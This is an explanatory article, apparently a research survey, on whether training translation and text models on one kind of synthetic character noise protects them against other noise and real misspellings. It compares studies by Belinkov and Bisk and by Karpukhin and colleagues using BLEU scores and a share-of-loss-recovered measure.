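# Does training on one kind of character noise protect text models against other typos and real misspellings?

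## Character noise and how its transfer is measured

Programs that translate, classify or search text lose accuracy when the text contains typos. A common remedy is to train them on text with artificial typos, but researchers disagree on whether this also helps with kinds of error that the training text did not contain. In machine translation, *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) found almost no benefit against such errors. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) found that training on a mixture of simple random edits recovered between a fifth and a half of the translation quality lost to real misspellings.

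### Kinds of character edit

A perturbation family is a class of character edits that follow one rule. Here are seven of them, applied to the word "noise".

| Family | Rule | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjacent swap | Two neighbouring letters change places | nosie |
| Inner scramble | All letters except the first and last take a random order | nisoe |
| Full scramble | All letters take a random order | iones |
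| Keyboard substitution | A letter from an adjacent key replaces the right one | noide |
| Random substitution | Any other letter replaces the right one | noqse |
| Deletion | One letter drops out | nose |
| Insertion | A random letter enters at a random place | noivse |

Belinkov and Bisk trained on the first four families. Karpukhin and colleagues trained on deletions, insertions, random substitutions and adjacent swaps, so adjacent swaps are the only family both studies trained on.

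Names for character noise vary between papers. Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017) call a random substitution a "character flip" in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*. In their survey, *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) illustrate keyboard errors with an extra character from a nearby key ("mi9sspell"), while Belinkov and Bisk's keyboard errors replace a letter. Two papers that report results on keyboard noise may therefore have tested different edits.

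Swaps and scrambles keep every letter but change the order. Substitutions replace a letter with one that does not belong there, leaving the word's length and the order of its other letters intact. Deletions and insertions change the word's length and the distance between the letters on either side. A deletion can also produce another real word, such as "nose".

Some families also overlap. If the first and last letters stay fixed, "noise" has five inner scrambles, two of which are adjacent swaps. Training on inner scrambles therefore exposes a model to swaps, at least occasionally. A single substitution can never produce a scramble, because it changes which letters the word contains.

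### Noise training

Noise training changes only the input text. Heigold and colleagues describe it as standard training on noisy sentences with correct labels. For example, a model might learn to translate German into English from sentence pairs such as "Das Wetter ist schön" and "The weather is nice". A program chooses one or more German words, say "Wetter", and applies an edit at a random place, such as a deletion, which gives "Das Weter ist schön". The English side stays the same, so the model is trained to produce "The weather is nice" from the misspelled sentence. Likewise, in a classification task the label is unchanged, so a misspelled complaint is still labeled a complaint.

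The two translation studies differed in how they selected words to alter. When Belinkov and Bisk trained on one synthetic family, they altered every word that the rule allowed (swaps and inner scrambles need at least four letters). Karpukhin and colleagues chose at random for each word, with a 60% chance of leaving it clean and a 10% chance of each of their four edits. Training that draws on several families uses a noise mixture. Belinkov and Bisk also tried mixtures, but drew one kind of noise for each sentence.

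The noise rate is the share of words or of characters that the program alters. Heigold and colleagues calculate that, at an average of six letters per word, replacing 10% of characters puts about one typo in every second word. Altering 10% of words puts one typo in every tenth word, so 10% noise measured by characters is about five times as dense as 10% noise measured by words.

### How a word reaches the model

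A neural network computes with lists of numbers, called vectors, so software has to cut the text into pieces and supply a vector for each piece. The effect of a typo depends largely on how the text is cut.

The simplest scheme gives each known word one vector. A misspelling such as "uesd" for "used" has no vector of its own, so the model receives the same placeholder as for any other unknown word and gets no information from the letters.

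Most current language models use subword tokenization, which splits words into frequent fragments called tokens. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 14 language models that differ only in their tokenizers, describes the usual methods. Byte-pair encoding repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text until the vocabulary reaches a set size. WordPiece and Unigram choose fragments by other statistical criteria. All three methods keep common words whole and split rarer ones.

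A typo turns a common word into a rare string, which the tokenizer may split differently. In an example from Heigold and colleagues, "used" is a single token, but swapping two letters gives "uesd", which splits into "u", "es" and "d". The word "purchase" normally splits into "purcha" and "se", but the scrambled form "pchasure" splits into "p", "cha" and "sure", none of which were in the original split. The model has to infer the meaning of "purchase" from tokens it has seen mostly in other words.

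How much a misspelling changes a word's tokens depends on the tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of the old spelling "capitall", which most of their tokenizers split into "capit" and "all", while the tokenizer of the multilingual model mBERT splits it into "capital" and "l". They also note that a tokenizer built from web text is more likely to have a single token for a very common typo such as "teh".

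Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured the disruption across five tokenizer families. At a noise rate of 10%, one substituted character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average. Deleting an entire word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. But when the two kinds of edit changed the same number of tokens, the word-level edit moved the model's internal representation about three times as far.

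A character CNN (convolutional neural network) builds a word's vector from its letters. Both translation studies used one to encode the source sentence. In Belinkov and Bisk's version, each letter has a vector of 25 numbers, and 1,000 filters slide along the word, each covering six letters at a time. A filter responds strongly where the letters under it match a pattern it has learned. The encoder keeps each filter's strongest response anywhere in the word, and those 1,000 values make up the word's vector.

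The network here reads letters directly instead of looking words up in a vocabulary, but its filters still depend on letters being in the expected places. A twelve-letter word has seven windows of six letters, ignoring any padding at the ends. A wrong second letter changes two of these windows, whereas swapping the sixth and seventh letters changes all seven. Karpukhin and colleagues note that this may make the vector of a misspelled word radically different from that of the correct one.

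Byte-level models have no learned vocabulary and process text as the bytes a computer stores. An unaccented English letter is one byte, so "used" and "uesd" are both four bytes long and differ only in the order of the middle two. The drawback is that the input is much longer than it would be with a learned vocabulary.

The evidence is mixed on whether splitting text into smaller pieces makes a model more robust, as the mechanism suggests it should. Tao and colleagues gave a character-level model and three subword models the same additional training on sentence similarity, then replaced 10% of characters at random. The character-level model kept 70% of its clean score, and the subword models kept 49% to 55%. But the models already differed in design and pretraining, so tokenization may not account for the entire gap. Altıntaş and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled comparison of 14 models,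 in which the byte-level model lost 14% of its accuracy on noisy English questions, close to the average of 15%. On English spelling and grammar errors it lost only 4%, the least of any model, against an average of 11%. The noisy questions included stray spaces and look-alike characters as well as typos, which may explain some of the difference. The general-knowledge part of the benchmark has only 40 original questions.

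### BLEU

Both translation studies report their results in BLEU, the standard automatic score for machine translation since 2002. It measures how much of the output's wording also occurs in a human reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

Here p1 is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, p2 is the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. BP penalizes outputs that are shorter than the reference. For those outputs it equals e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output, and otherwise it equals 1. Without this penalty, a system could score well by translating only the few words it was likely to get right.

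Suppose the reference reads "the train leaves at nine every morning" and the system produces "the train departs at nine every morning". Six of the seven words match, as do four of the six pairs of consecutive words, two of the five triples and one of the four quadruples. The sentences are the same length, so there is no brevity penalty, and the BLEU score is about 49 out of 100, even though the synonym preserves the meaning.

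A BLEU score therefore means little for a single sentence, so researchers add up the matches over a whole test set and compare systems on that same set. The two translation studies are fairly easy to compare because both translated French, German and Czech into English and used the IWSLT 2016 benchmark of transcribed talks. For example, Belinkov and Bisk's character CNN, trained on clean French, scored 42.5 on clean text and 10.5 when every word of four or more letters contained a swap.

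### Three tests of a noise-trained model

A claim that training on noise, such as swapped adjacent characters, "improves robustness" can rest on any of three quite different tests.

The easiest test for a model trained on adjacent swaps is new text with adjacent swaps. This is matched training. Success shows that the model has learned to undo swaps rather than memorised a list, because the program makes fresh errors in sentences that were not in its training data. However, the test doesn't include a new kind of error.

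A second test uses a synthetic family that was missing from training, such as keyboard substitutions or deletions, and a gain on it counts as transfer. In the strictest routine version, leave-one-out training, the model trains on every available family except the one in the test. Families can still overlap, so a gain on swaps after training on inner scrambles is weaker evidence of transfer than a gain on keyboard errors would be.

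The remaining test uses natural noise, meaning misspellings that people produced. If a model trained only on synthetic noise improves on this test, the gain is also transfer, and users of a translation system would notice it. Good results on an unseen synthetic family do not guarantee this gain, because people's errors follow sound, grammar and habit as well as keyboard layout. Training a model on natural misspellings and testing it on more from the same collection counts as matched training, even though the errors are real.

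Natural noise comes in two forms. Some test sets keep misspellings in the text where people wrote them, such as Reddit posts. Others use lookup-table injection. Researchers collect pairs of correct words and misspellings from sources such as Wikipedia's edit history or corrected essays by language learners. A program then replaces words in clean text that appear in the collection with one of their recorded misspellings.

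Belinkov and Bisk injected errors because they had no translated corpus that contained natural ones, and Karpukhin and colleagues tested on errors injected in the same way. The German table lists errors for only 1,344 words, but these make up 40% of the running words in Belinkov and Bisk's test set. Sperduti and Moreo call the result "hybrid" rather than natural. The label is somewhat justified, since the errors are real but a program places them and draws them uniformly, regardless of how often people make each one.

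### The share of loss recovered

Measuring transfer takes three scores. Two belong to the model trained on clean text: its score on clean text and its score on noisy text. The third is the score on the same noisy text after noise training. Together they give the share of loss recovered:

share of loss recovered = (noisy score after noise training − noisy score before) / (clean score − noisy score before)

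In an invented example, a model trained on clean text scores 30 on clean text and 10 on noisy text, and noise training raises the noisy score to 16. Noise lowered the score by 20 points and noise training recovered 6 of them, so the share recovered is 6/20, or 30%. A share of zero means noise training did not help, and a negative share means it lowered the noisy score.

The raw gain of 6 points cannot replace the share of lost points recovered when noise rates differ, because heavier noise lowers the score more and leaves more points to recover. If lighter noise had lowered the score only from 30 to 28, and training had raised it to 29.5, the gain would be 1.5 points but the share would be 75%.

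The German results of Karpukhin and colleagues show the same effect in real data. Noise training gained 3.4 BLEU when about 10% of words had natural misspellings and 10.9 BLEU when 39% did. The second gain is about three times the first, but the share of the loss recovered was similar, at 54% and 50%, because the misspellings had lowered the score by 6.3 points in the first case and 21.7 in the second.

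Other papers report figures that measure how much noise damages one model, but not how much of that damage training repairs. Sperduti and Moreo give the difference between clean and noisy scores as the usual measure, and Altıntaş and colleagues divide that difference by the clean score.

The share becomes erratic when the noise has barely lowered the score. In Karpukhin and colleagues' lightest Czech test, misspellings in 1.6% of words lowered BLEU by 0.85, and noise training lowered the score on the misspelled text by a further 0.12. The resulting share of −14% would suggest real harm, but the difference behind it is too small to mean much. The share also leaves out any loss on clean text. In the German experiment, noise training lowered the clean score from 34.2 to 33.5, a small loss, but one that would apply to almost every sentence in a system whose users rarely misspell.

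## The case that noise training protects only against the noise it used

The view that noise training does not transfer rests mainly on an experiment that Belinkov and Bisk presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018. They trained a separate translation model on each of several kinds of character noise and tested every model on every kind. Each model did well on the kind of noise it was trained on, but the models trained on synthetic noise did about as badly on natural misspellings as a model trained on clean text.

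### The experiment

The data were transcripts of TED talks with English translations. There were 235,000 sentence pairs for French, 210,000 for German and 122,000 for Czech, and the test sets had about 800 to 1,400 sentences each. In the model that Belinkov and Bisk trained, the word vectors from the character CNN go through two LSTM layers (long short-term memory, a type of network that reads a sequence in order and carries information forward). Two more LSTM layers then produce the English translation one whole word at a time.

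The study's four kinds of synthetic noise were adjacent swaps, inner scrambles, full scrambles and keyboard substitutions. Adjacent swaps and inner scrambles never moved a word's first or last letter. Full scrambles and keyboard substitutions applied to every word in the text.

The misspellings used as natural noise came from Wikipedia edits for French, from Wikipedia edits and learners' essays for German, and from essays by non-native speakers for Czech. They altered 41% of the words in the French test set, 40% in the German and 51% in the Czech, so the natural test text had far fewer misspelled words than the text with full scrambles or keyboard errors.

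### Models trained on clean text

For German and Czech, Belinkov and Bisk also tested two systems that other researchers had built. Char2char reads and writes single characters, and Nematus works on subword tokens. Neither had any noise training.

All three systems did too badly on noisy German to be usable for translation. Full scrambles reduced each of them to about 1 BLEU or less. Keyboard errors change only one letter per word, yet they cut Nematus from 34.2 to 0.6, char2char from 30.0 to 3.0 and the character CNN from 34.8 to 6.4. Reading letters instead of subword tokens helped somewhat with these errors. Natural errors did the least damage, leaving scores between 10.7 and 14.0.

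People cope with scrambled letters much better than translation models do. Belinkov and Bisk used the German version of a popular internet text with scrambled letters, which claims that readers can understand words as long as the first and last letters stay in place. A native speaker who did not know the text translated it properly. The character CNN's translation included the phrase "a little bit of crude oil in a little bit of recycling".

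Belinkov and Bisk also tested whether an ordinary spell-checker would solve the problem. They ran text with natural errors through Google Translate, before and after accepting the first suggestion of Google's spell-checker for each mistake. In German, natural errors had cut the score from 38.7 to 18.6, and spell-checking raised it to 25.0, recovering 32% of the loss. In French, it recovered 18%. In Czech, where the checker often offered a long list of possible word forms, the corrected text scored slightly lower than the misspelled text.

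### Training on one kind of noise

The next table gives BLEU scores for the character CNN after training on clean text or on a single kind of noise. Scores are in bold where the model was trained and tested on the same kind of text.

| Language | Training text | Clean | Swaps | Inner scrambles | Full scrambles | Keyboard | Natural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | Clean | 34.8 | 9.3 | 8.4 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
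| German | Swaps | 32.7 | **34.8** | 29.0 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 13.4 |
| German | Inner scrambles | 34.3 | 34.3 | **34.3** | 3.5 | 5.1 | 14.4 |
| German | Full scrambles | 33.7 | 33.4 | 33.8 | **33.6** | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| German | Keyboard | 32.9 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 1.2 | **33.3** | 13.9 |
| German | Natural | 25.8 | 8.2 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 4.8 | **34.6** |
| French | Clean | 42.5 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| French | Swaps | 39.0 | **42.6** | 33.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
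| French | Inner scrambles | 42.5 | 42.2 | **42.2** | 3.4 | 6.2 | 18.2 |
| French | Full scrambles | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.1 | **39.7** | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| French | Keyboard | 38.5 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 1.1 | **38.9** | 16.9 |
| French | Natural | 28.8 | 12.5 | 8.4 | 1.0 | 6.6 | **36.0** |

(In another version of the paper, the German row for full scrambles repeats three of the French scores, evidently by mistake.)

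Matched training recovered between 95% and 100% of the loss for every kind of noise in German. In French it recovered at least 89% for each synthetic family and 74% for natural errors. So the character CNN can learn to recognize misspelled words, including completely scrambled ones.

Training on full scrambles also protected against the milder scrambles. The German model scored 33.4 on swaps and 33.8 on inner scrambles, recovering about 95% of the loss in each case. But German and French models trained on swaps or inner scrambles scored at most 3.5 on full scrambles.

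A likely reason is that full scrambles teach the model to ignore letter order altogether. The German model's scores on clean text and on all three kinds of reordering are within half a point of each other. Frequent exposure to inner scrambles can't explain this, because a random shuffle of six different letters leaves both the first and last in place only once in 30 times. A model trained on inner scrambles can still rely on the first and last letters, and loses that help when they move.

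The results for swaps are less clear-cut than the paper's summary that models trained on full scrambles can translate the other two kinds "but not vice versa". Swap training recovered 78% of the loss on inner scrambles in German and 73% in French. Some of this recovery is due to the overlap between swaps and inner scrambles. But longer words have many inner scrambles that a single swap cannot produce, so the model probably learned something more general about misplaced letters.

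Training on keyboard errors did not help with scrambles. The German model trained this way scored within one point of the clean-trained model on all three kinds of scramble. In all three languages, every model trained on one kind of scramble scored lower on keyboard errors than the clean-trained model did. Training on full scrambles lowered the keyboard score most, from 6.4 to 3.0 in German and from 8.3 to 3.1 in French. This is consistent with the model having stopped using letter order, because one wrong letter does more damage if the model recognises a word only by the letters it contains.

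Natural errors matter most to users, and training on one family of synthetic noise gave almost no gain on them. The German models trained this way scored between 13.4 and 14.5 BLEU, compared with 14.0 for the clean-trained model. The French models scored between 16.4 and 18.2, compared with 17.4. Across the three languages, nine of the twelve models did worse than the clean-trained model, and the largest gain was 0.8 BLEU.

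Only models trained on text with natural errors translated such errors well. Their scores of 34.6 in German and 36.0 in French overstate how well they would handle new misspellings, because the errors in the training and test text came from the same lists. Those models were also no better than the clean-trained model on most synthetic noise, and on clean text they lost 9 points in German and nearly 14 in French. Both the German and French models translated misspelled text much better than correct text, probably because Belinkov and Bisk misspelled every listed word each time it appeared in training, so the correct spelling hardly ever appeared.

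### Training on mixtures

The damage from full scrambles suggests that a model trained on one kind of noise can specialise in it. Mixed noise makes this harder, so Belinkov and Bisk also trained models on mixtures of full scrambles, keyboard errors and natural errors.

They treat scrambles, keyboard errors and natural errors as three broad classes of noise. Each mixture of two classes is a leave-one-out test for the third. The shares of loss recovered below are calculated from their BLEU scores.

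| Training mixture | Tested on | German | French | Czech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full scrambles + keyboard | Natural | 8% | 5% | −9% |
| Full scrambles + natural | Keyboard | −6% | −5% | −7% |
| Keyboard + natural | Full scrambles | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Keyboard + natural | Inner scrambles | 2% | 3% | −5% |
| Keyboard + natural | Swaps | 17% | 21% | 0% |

The top row shows Belinkov and Bisk's closest test of whether training on mixed synthetic noise protects against natural misspellings. In German, this training raised the score on natural errors from 14.02 to 15.59. The clean score was 34.79, so natural errors had lowered the score by 20.77 points, and the training recovered 1.57 of them, or about 8%. In French, the score rose from 17.42 to 18.71, recovering about 5% of the loss. In Czech, it fell from 10.20 to 8.72.

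These gains are small for a model that had learned to translate text with the letters of every word in random order. Accepting a spell-checker's first suggestion recovered a share about four times as large in German and more than three times as large in French, although that test used a different translation system.

Two of these results count against this case. In German and French, the mixture of full scrambles and keyboard errors did better on natural errors than training on either one alone. In French, each alone had lowered the score on natural errors by more than half a point, but together they raised it by 1.3 points. The mixture of keyboard and natural errors also recovered about a fifth of the French loss on swaps, compared with 6% for natural errors alone and nothing for keyboard errors alone. The gains are small and absent in Czech, but they suggest that results from training on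 one kind of noise may understate what a mixture can do.

When the mixture contained all three classes, the model handled all of them.

| Language | Clean | Swaps | Inner scrambles | Full scrambles | Keyboard | Natural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 31.3 | 30.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 31.6 |
| French | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |
| Czech | 21.3 | 21.3 | 20.4 | 19.9 | 19.3 | 18.4 |

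This model had the best average score across the six tests in every language. On natural errors, it recovered 85% of the loss in German, 57% in French and 52% in Czech. It also handled the scrambled internet text fairly well, but added a "technology" that the original does not mention.

Scores on clean text fell by 3.5 BLEU for German, 4.7 for Czech and 5.6 for French. But the same network, trained with the same procedure, went from 15.6 to 31.6 BLEU on natural German errors when natural errors were added to the mixture of full scrambles and keyboard errors. The network therefore had enough capacity to handle several kinds of noise at once. Without natural errors in its training, it lacked a way to generalize from scrambles and wrong keys to the mistakes that people make.

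### An encoder that ignores letter order

Noise training is meant to teach a model to tolerate misspellings. Belinkov and Bisk tried building that tolerance into the encoder instead, with a model they call meanChar. It represents each word by the average of its letters' vectors. The average does not depend on letter order, so "noise", "nosie" and "iones" all get the same vector, and scrambling the letters within words does not change the translation.

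Because meanChar ignores letter order, its scores after clean training were the same with or without scrambling, at 34.3 on French and 27.5 on German. The character CNN, also trained on clean text, scored only 1.7 and 1.0 on fully scrambled words. But ignoring letter order loses information, and on clean text meanChar scored about 7 to 8 points below the character CNN. In Czech it scored only 3.7 even on clean text, which Belinkov and Bisk suggest may be due to the language's more complex word forms.

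The invariance did not help with any other kind of error. On keyboard errors, meanChar scored 4.3 in French and 3.3 in German, and on natural errors it scored 12.6 and 9.4. All four scores are lower than the character CNN's, and meanChar's lower clean score does not fully explain the gap. On natural errors, meanChar kept 37% of its clean score in French and 34% in German, whereas the character CNN kept about 41% and 40%. An encoder can therefore be immune to one kind of noise and slightly more vulnerable than usual to others.

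Belinkov and Bisk also trained meanChar on noise, with erratic results. This encoder represents a scrambled word the same way as the clean one, so adding full scrambles to keyboard noise amounts to adding clean sentences. Yet this lowered the French score on keyboard errors from 29.8 to 11.1 BLEU and raised the German score from 8.8 to 22.4. Training on all three classes of noise left the French model at about 3 BLEU on every test. These swings look more like unstable training than an effect of the noise, so they are weak evidence for or against transfer.

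### What Belinkov and Bisk concluded

Belinkov and Bisk conclude that scrambles, keyboard errors and natural errors "are not mutually-beneficial", and that only models trained on natural noise can reasonably translate it. They contrast this with people, who can read scrambled words without training. They argue that human errors differ in kind from their synthetic ones, and support this with a hand analysis of about 40 German misspellings. They recommend synthetic noise that draws on phonetics and syntax, and networks designed to tolerate errors they have never seen.

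Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) partially replicated Belinkov and Bisk's experiment in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, using the original script to generate the noise, the same source of TED talks and a similar character CNN. They trained models on keyboard errors and on full scrambles in all three languages. Five of the six models scored lower on natural errors than the clean-trained model, and the sixth, a German model trained on full scrambles, scored 0.7 BLEU higher. The failure of these two kinds of noise to transfer to natural errors is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one set of training runs.

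*Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024) still calls it an open question whether synthetic noise in general fails to transfer. It cites Belinkov and Bisk as one of several studies with contradictory conclusions.

Belinkov and Bisk's experiment cannot settle whether noise training protects only against the noise it used, because their synthetic noise never included deletions or insertions, as Karpukhin and colleagues point out. A model trained on full scrambles and keyboard errors got no training on words that had lost or gained a letter, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren" ("to experience"), an error from the German collection. Belinkov and Bisk showed that training on reordered and substituted letters does not prepare a model for such words, but they did not test whether training on other missing and added letters would.

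Ebrahimi and colleagues trained another of their models on a mixture of substitutions, insertions, deletions and swaps. It recovered 20% of the loss on natural errors in German, 13% in French and 5% in Czech. When they instead used the network's gradients to pick the edit that would hurt the translation most, the shares rose to 31%, 24% and 16%. None of these models had trained on the natural errors.

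This is more transfer than Belinkov and Bisk found in any language, but it doesn't isolate the effect of deletions and insertions. Ebrahimi and colleagues also replaced letters with any other letter, not just one on a neighbouring key. They matched the proportions of the four edits to those in the natural errors, so the training used some information about the test.

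## The case that mixed synthetic noise covers natural misspellings

Karpukhin and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research, argue that a translation model can learn to handle real misspellings from random edits alone, with almost no loss on clean text. They trained on a mixture of noise that used no information about the errors in the test, and they report more transfer than Ebrahimi and colleagues did.

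### The mixture and the test

The mixture leaves 60% of words clean and divides the rest equally among deletions, insertions, random substitutions and adjacent swaps. A program picks the position of each edit at random, but swaps never move the first or last letter, and one-letter words stay as they are.

The errors are new on each pass over the training data. With a 26-letter alphabet, the four edits can turn a six-letter word into more than 300 different strings, so the model is unlikely to memorise them all. Karpukhin and colleagues compare the method to dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it does not depend on any one part.

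Their model is a transformer, the design behind most current language models, with a character CNN that encodes the source words. They trained it on about 200,000 sentence pairs per language. They added synthetic noise only to the training sentences and natural errors only to the test sentences. They added neither to the validation data, which researchers use to monitor training.

Karpukhin and colleagues kept natural errors out of training because collecting them takes a lot of work for each new language. Another reason was that misspellings vary between groups of people and change over time, so a collection may not match the errors a system later has to process.

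### Results in three languages

Karpukhin and colleagues set the program to misspell 6.25%, 25% or all of the words in the test text, but it could only alter words with a recorded misspelling. The table gives the share of words it actually altered and the two models' BLEU scores. The 6.25% setting appears only in the first version of their paper.

| Language | Misspelled words | Clean training | Mixture | Gain | Share of loss recovered |
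| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 | −0.67 | – |
| German | 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 | +0.22 | 15% |
| German | 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 | +3.39 | 54% |
| German | 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 | +10.85 | 50% |
| French | 0% | 39.61 | 39.94 | +0.33 | – |
| French | 3.3% | 37.34 | 38.49 | +1.15 | 51% |
| French | 13.5% | 30.48 | 34.07 | +3.59 | 39% |
| French | 53.7% | 11.48 | 19.43 | +7.95 | 28% |
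| Czech | 0% | 27.48 | 27.09 | −0.39 | – |
| Czech | 1.6% | 26.63 | 26.51 | −0.12 | −14% |
| Czech | 6.1% | 24.31 | 24.91 | +0.60 | 19% |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.64 | 18.91 | +2.27 | 21% |

At the highest rate, training on the mixture recovered half the loss in German, 28% in French (7.95 of 28.13 points) and 21% in Czech (2.27 of 10.84).

These shares are far above the 8% in German and 5% in French that Belinkov and Bisk got from a mixture of full scrambles and keyboard errors. The same mixture made Czech worse. The shares are also above the 32% and 18% that a spell-checker recovered in German and French, although it worked with a different translation system. Scores on clean text fell by less than one point in every language, whereas Belinkov and Bisk's model for all three classes of noise lost between 3.5 and 5.6 points.

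Karpukhin and colleagues also trained on natural errors, to find the best result that noise training could achieve. They divided the collected misspellings into two parts, trained on one and tested on the other. The model performed much like one trained without noise, though they do not report the score. They suggest that the natural errors had too little variety for the model to generalize.

This adds to the doubt about Belinkov and Bisk's success with natural training errors, which came from the same lists as the test errors. It also strengthens the case for training on random edits, which helped with misspellings the model had not seen, while training on a sample of real misspellings did not.

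The gains shrink quickly as misspellings become rarer. At the lowest error rate, they were +0.22 in German, +1.15 in French and −0.12 in Czech. The German model also lost 0.67 on clean text. If scores change linearly between the two German results, noise training starts to help in German when about 1.8% of words are misspelled, or roughly one in fifty. The equivalent figure for Czech is about 2.3%, while the French model gained a little even on clean text. Karpukhin and colleagues report one score per setting, so differences of a few tenths may be chance.

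The mixture therefore "covers" natural misspellings only in a fairly modest sense. On text with dense misspellings, a model trained on the mixture still loses between half and four fifths as much as the clean-trained model. It remains 10.9 points below the clean score in German and 20.2 below in French. When misspellings are sparse, there is little loss to recover, and the gain may be too small to detect.

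### Which edits did the work

Karpukhin and colleagues trained German models on one family of noise at a time, and then on the mixture with one family removed, to see what each family contributed. They tested every model at the highest rate of natural errors, where the model trained on clean text scored 12.49 BLEU and the one trained on the full mixture scored 23.34.

| Family | Trained on this family alone | Gain over clean training | Mixture without this family | Cost of removing it |
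| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | 17.39 | +4.90 | 14.96 | 8.38 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | +2.51 | 18.81 | 4.53 |
| Swap | 14.04 | +1.55 | 23.07 | 0.27 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | −0.50 | 20.23 | 3.11 |

Deletion ranks first in both comparisons and insertion second. Karpukhin and colleagues saw the same trend in French and Czech. Without deletions, the other three families together reached only 14.96, about the same as insertions alone.

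The gains from training on each of the four noise families separately add up to 8.46 points, while training on the full mixture gained 10.85. The families may reinforce each other, but the mixture also altered 40% of words, compared with 10% for each family alone.

Substitution shows most clearly that the value of a noise family depends on which other families it is mixed with. Training on substitution alone lowered the score by half a point, yet the mixture scored 3.11 points lower without it. Testing each family only on its own would have led to substitution being discarded. Training on swaps alone raised the score by 1.55 points, but the mixture did almost as well without them. This may be because a swap is equivalent to deleting a letter and reinserting it one place later, so a model trained on deletions and insertions has already seen something similar.

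### Why the earlier models failed

Karpukhin and colleagues conjecture that deletions and insertions matter because they change the distances between letters. In the German word "erfahren", one letter separates the "a" from the following "r". The misspelling "erfaren" drops the "h", so a filter in the character CNN that has learned the pattern "fahr" no longer matches exactly. To translate words with missing or extra letters, the encoder has to tolerate small, unexpected shifts in letter position.

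On this account, Belinkov and Bisk's models failed on natural errors because they trained without deletions or insertions and so had no practice with such shifts. The ablation offers some support, since without deletions Karpukhin and colleagues' German mixture recovered only 11% of the loss, close to the 8% from Belinkov and Bisk's mixture.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Full scrambles move letters much further than a deletion does, but training on scrambles raised the score of Belinkov and Bisk's German model on natural errors by only half a point. Karpukhin and colleagues could answer that a full scramble never changes a word's length, and that it teaches a model to ignore letter order instead of tolerating small shifts. The swap results are harder to explain, because both studies trained on swaps. This training raised the German score on natural errors by 1.55 points in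 one study and lowered it by about 0.6 in the other, so the experiments must differ in more than their choice of edits.

Deletion may also help simply because there are few ways to delete a letter. A six-letter word has at most six single-letter deletions, compared with 150 substitutions. For a common word, training probably includes every possible single-letter deletion, including the ones people make. Insertions fit this explanation less well, because they can turn a six-letter word into more than 170 different strings, yet they came second in the ablation.

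Karpukhin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that training an ordinary character CNN on noise worked better than using encoders designed to ignore letter order, like Belinkov and Bisk's meanChar.

### No clear gain on Reddit posts

The mixture did not help when Karpukhin and colleagues tested on text with its original errors. They used a data set of Reddit comments with professional translations, which Michel and Neubig built for testing translation of noisy text (*MTNT*, 2018). Michel and Neubig selected comments that differed from ordinary training text. An English or French comment had to contain at least one word absent from a large reference corpus, and at least one line to which a language model trained on that corpus assigned a very low probability. The test sets have about 1,000 sentences for each direction of translation.

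Training on the mixture lowered the English-to-French score from 21.1 to 20.6 BLEU and raised the French-to-English score from 23.6 to 24.1. Karpukhin and colleagues call this preliminary because they did not try many noise settings, but they doubt that synthetic noise would help much. They note that misspellings are not especially frequent in these comments, which also differ from standard text in their new words and names, foreign terms, grammar and emoticons. Many of the unusual spellings are also far from the standard form. Shortening the French "catholique" to "catho", for example, takes five deletions, but the mixture makes at most one edit per word.

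Michel and Neubig ran a spell-checker over English Reddit comments and counted 2.18 spelling errors per 100 words, ten times the 0.21 in a standard news test set. In French the figures were 4.6 and 2.8, though the French checker seemed to count proper nouns as errors. But the English rate of 2.18% is slightly below the lightest German rate in the injected tests, where the mixture gained only 0.22 BLEU. A change of half a point in either direction is therefore about what we should expect from those tests, and it does not show that the mixture fails on typos in Reddit posts.

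The comments can't settle the matter because no cleaned version of them exists, as *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* points out. Without one, nobody can tell how many points the misspellings lowered the score, so the share of that loss recovered can't be calculated.

A competition on the same kind of data gives another reason for caution. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2019) describes the competition's Reddit comments as a mixture of spelling variation, grammar errors, unfamiliar subject matter and stylistic word choice. The winning team trained on misspellings extracted from Reddit text, together with common errors such as "your" for "you're" (Bérard, Calapodescu and Roux, 2019, *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task*). This should have been an easier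 case than random edits, because the misspellings came from the same website as the test data.

Yet Bérard and colleagues found that this noise, along with special handling of capitals and emojis, had "little to no impact" on BLEU. They conclude that these problems are too rare for BLEU to measure accurately, and suggest testing on text with more of them, such as text with injected errors like those of Karpukhin and colleagues. Most of their gains came from filtering the training data and adapting to Reddit. They also gained 5 BLEU from English to French just by changing the style of the quotation marks and apostrophes in the output, so punctuation differences can easily hide a small improvement on typos.

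### Imitating social-media noise

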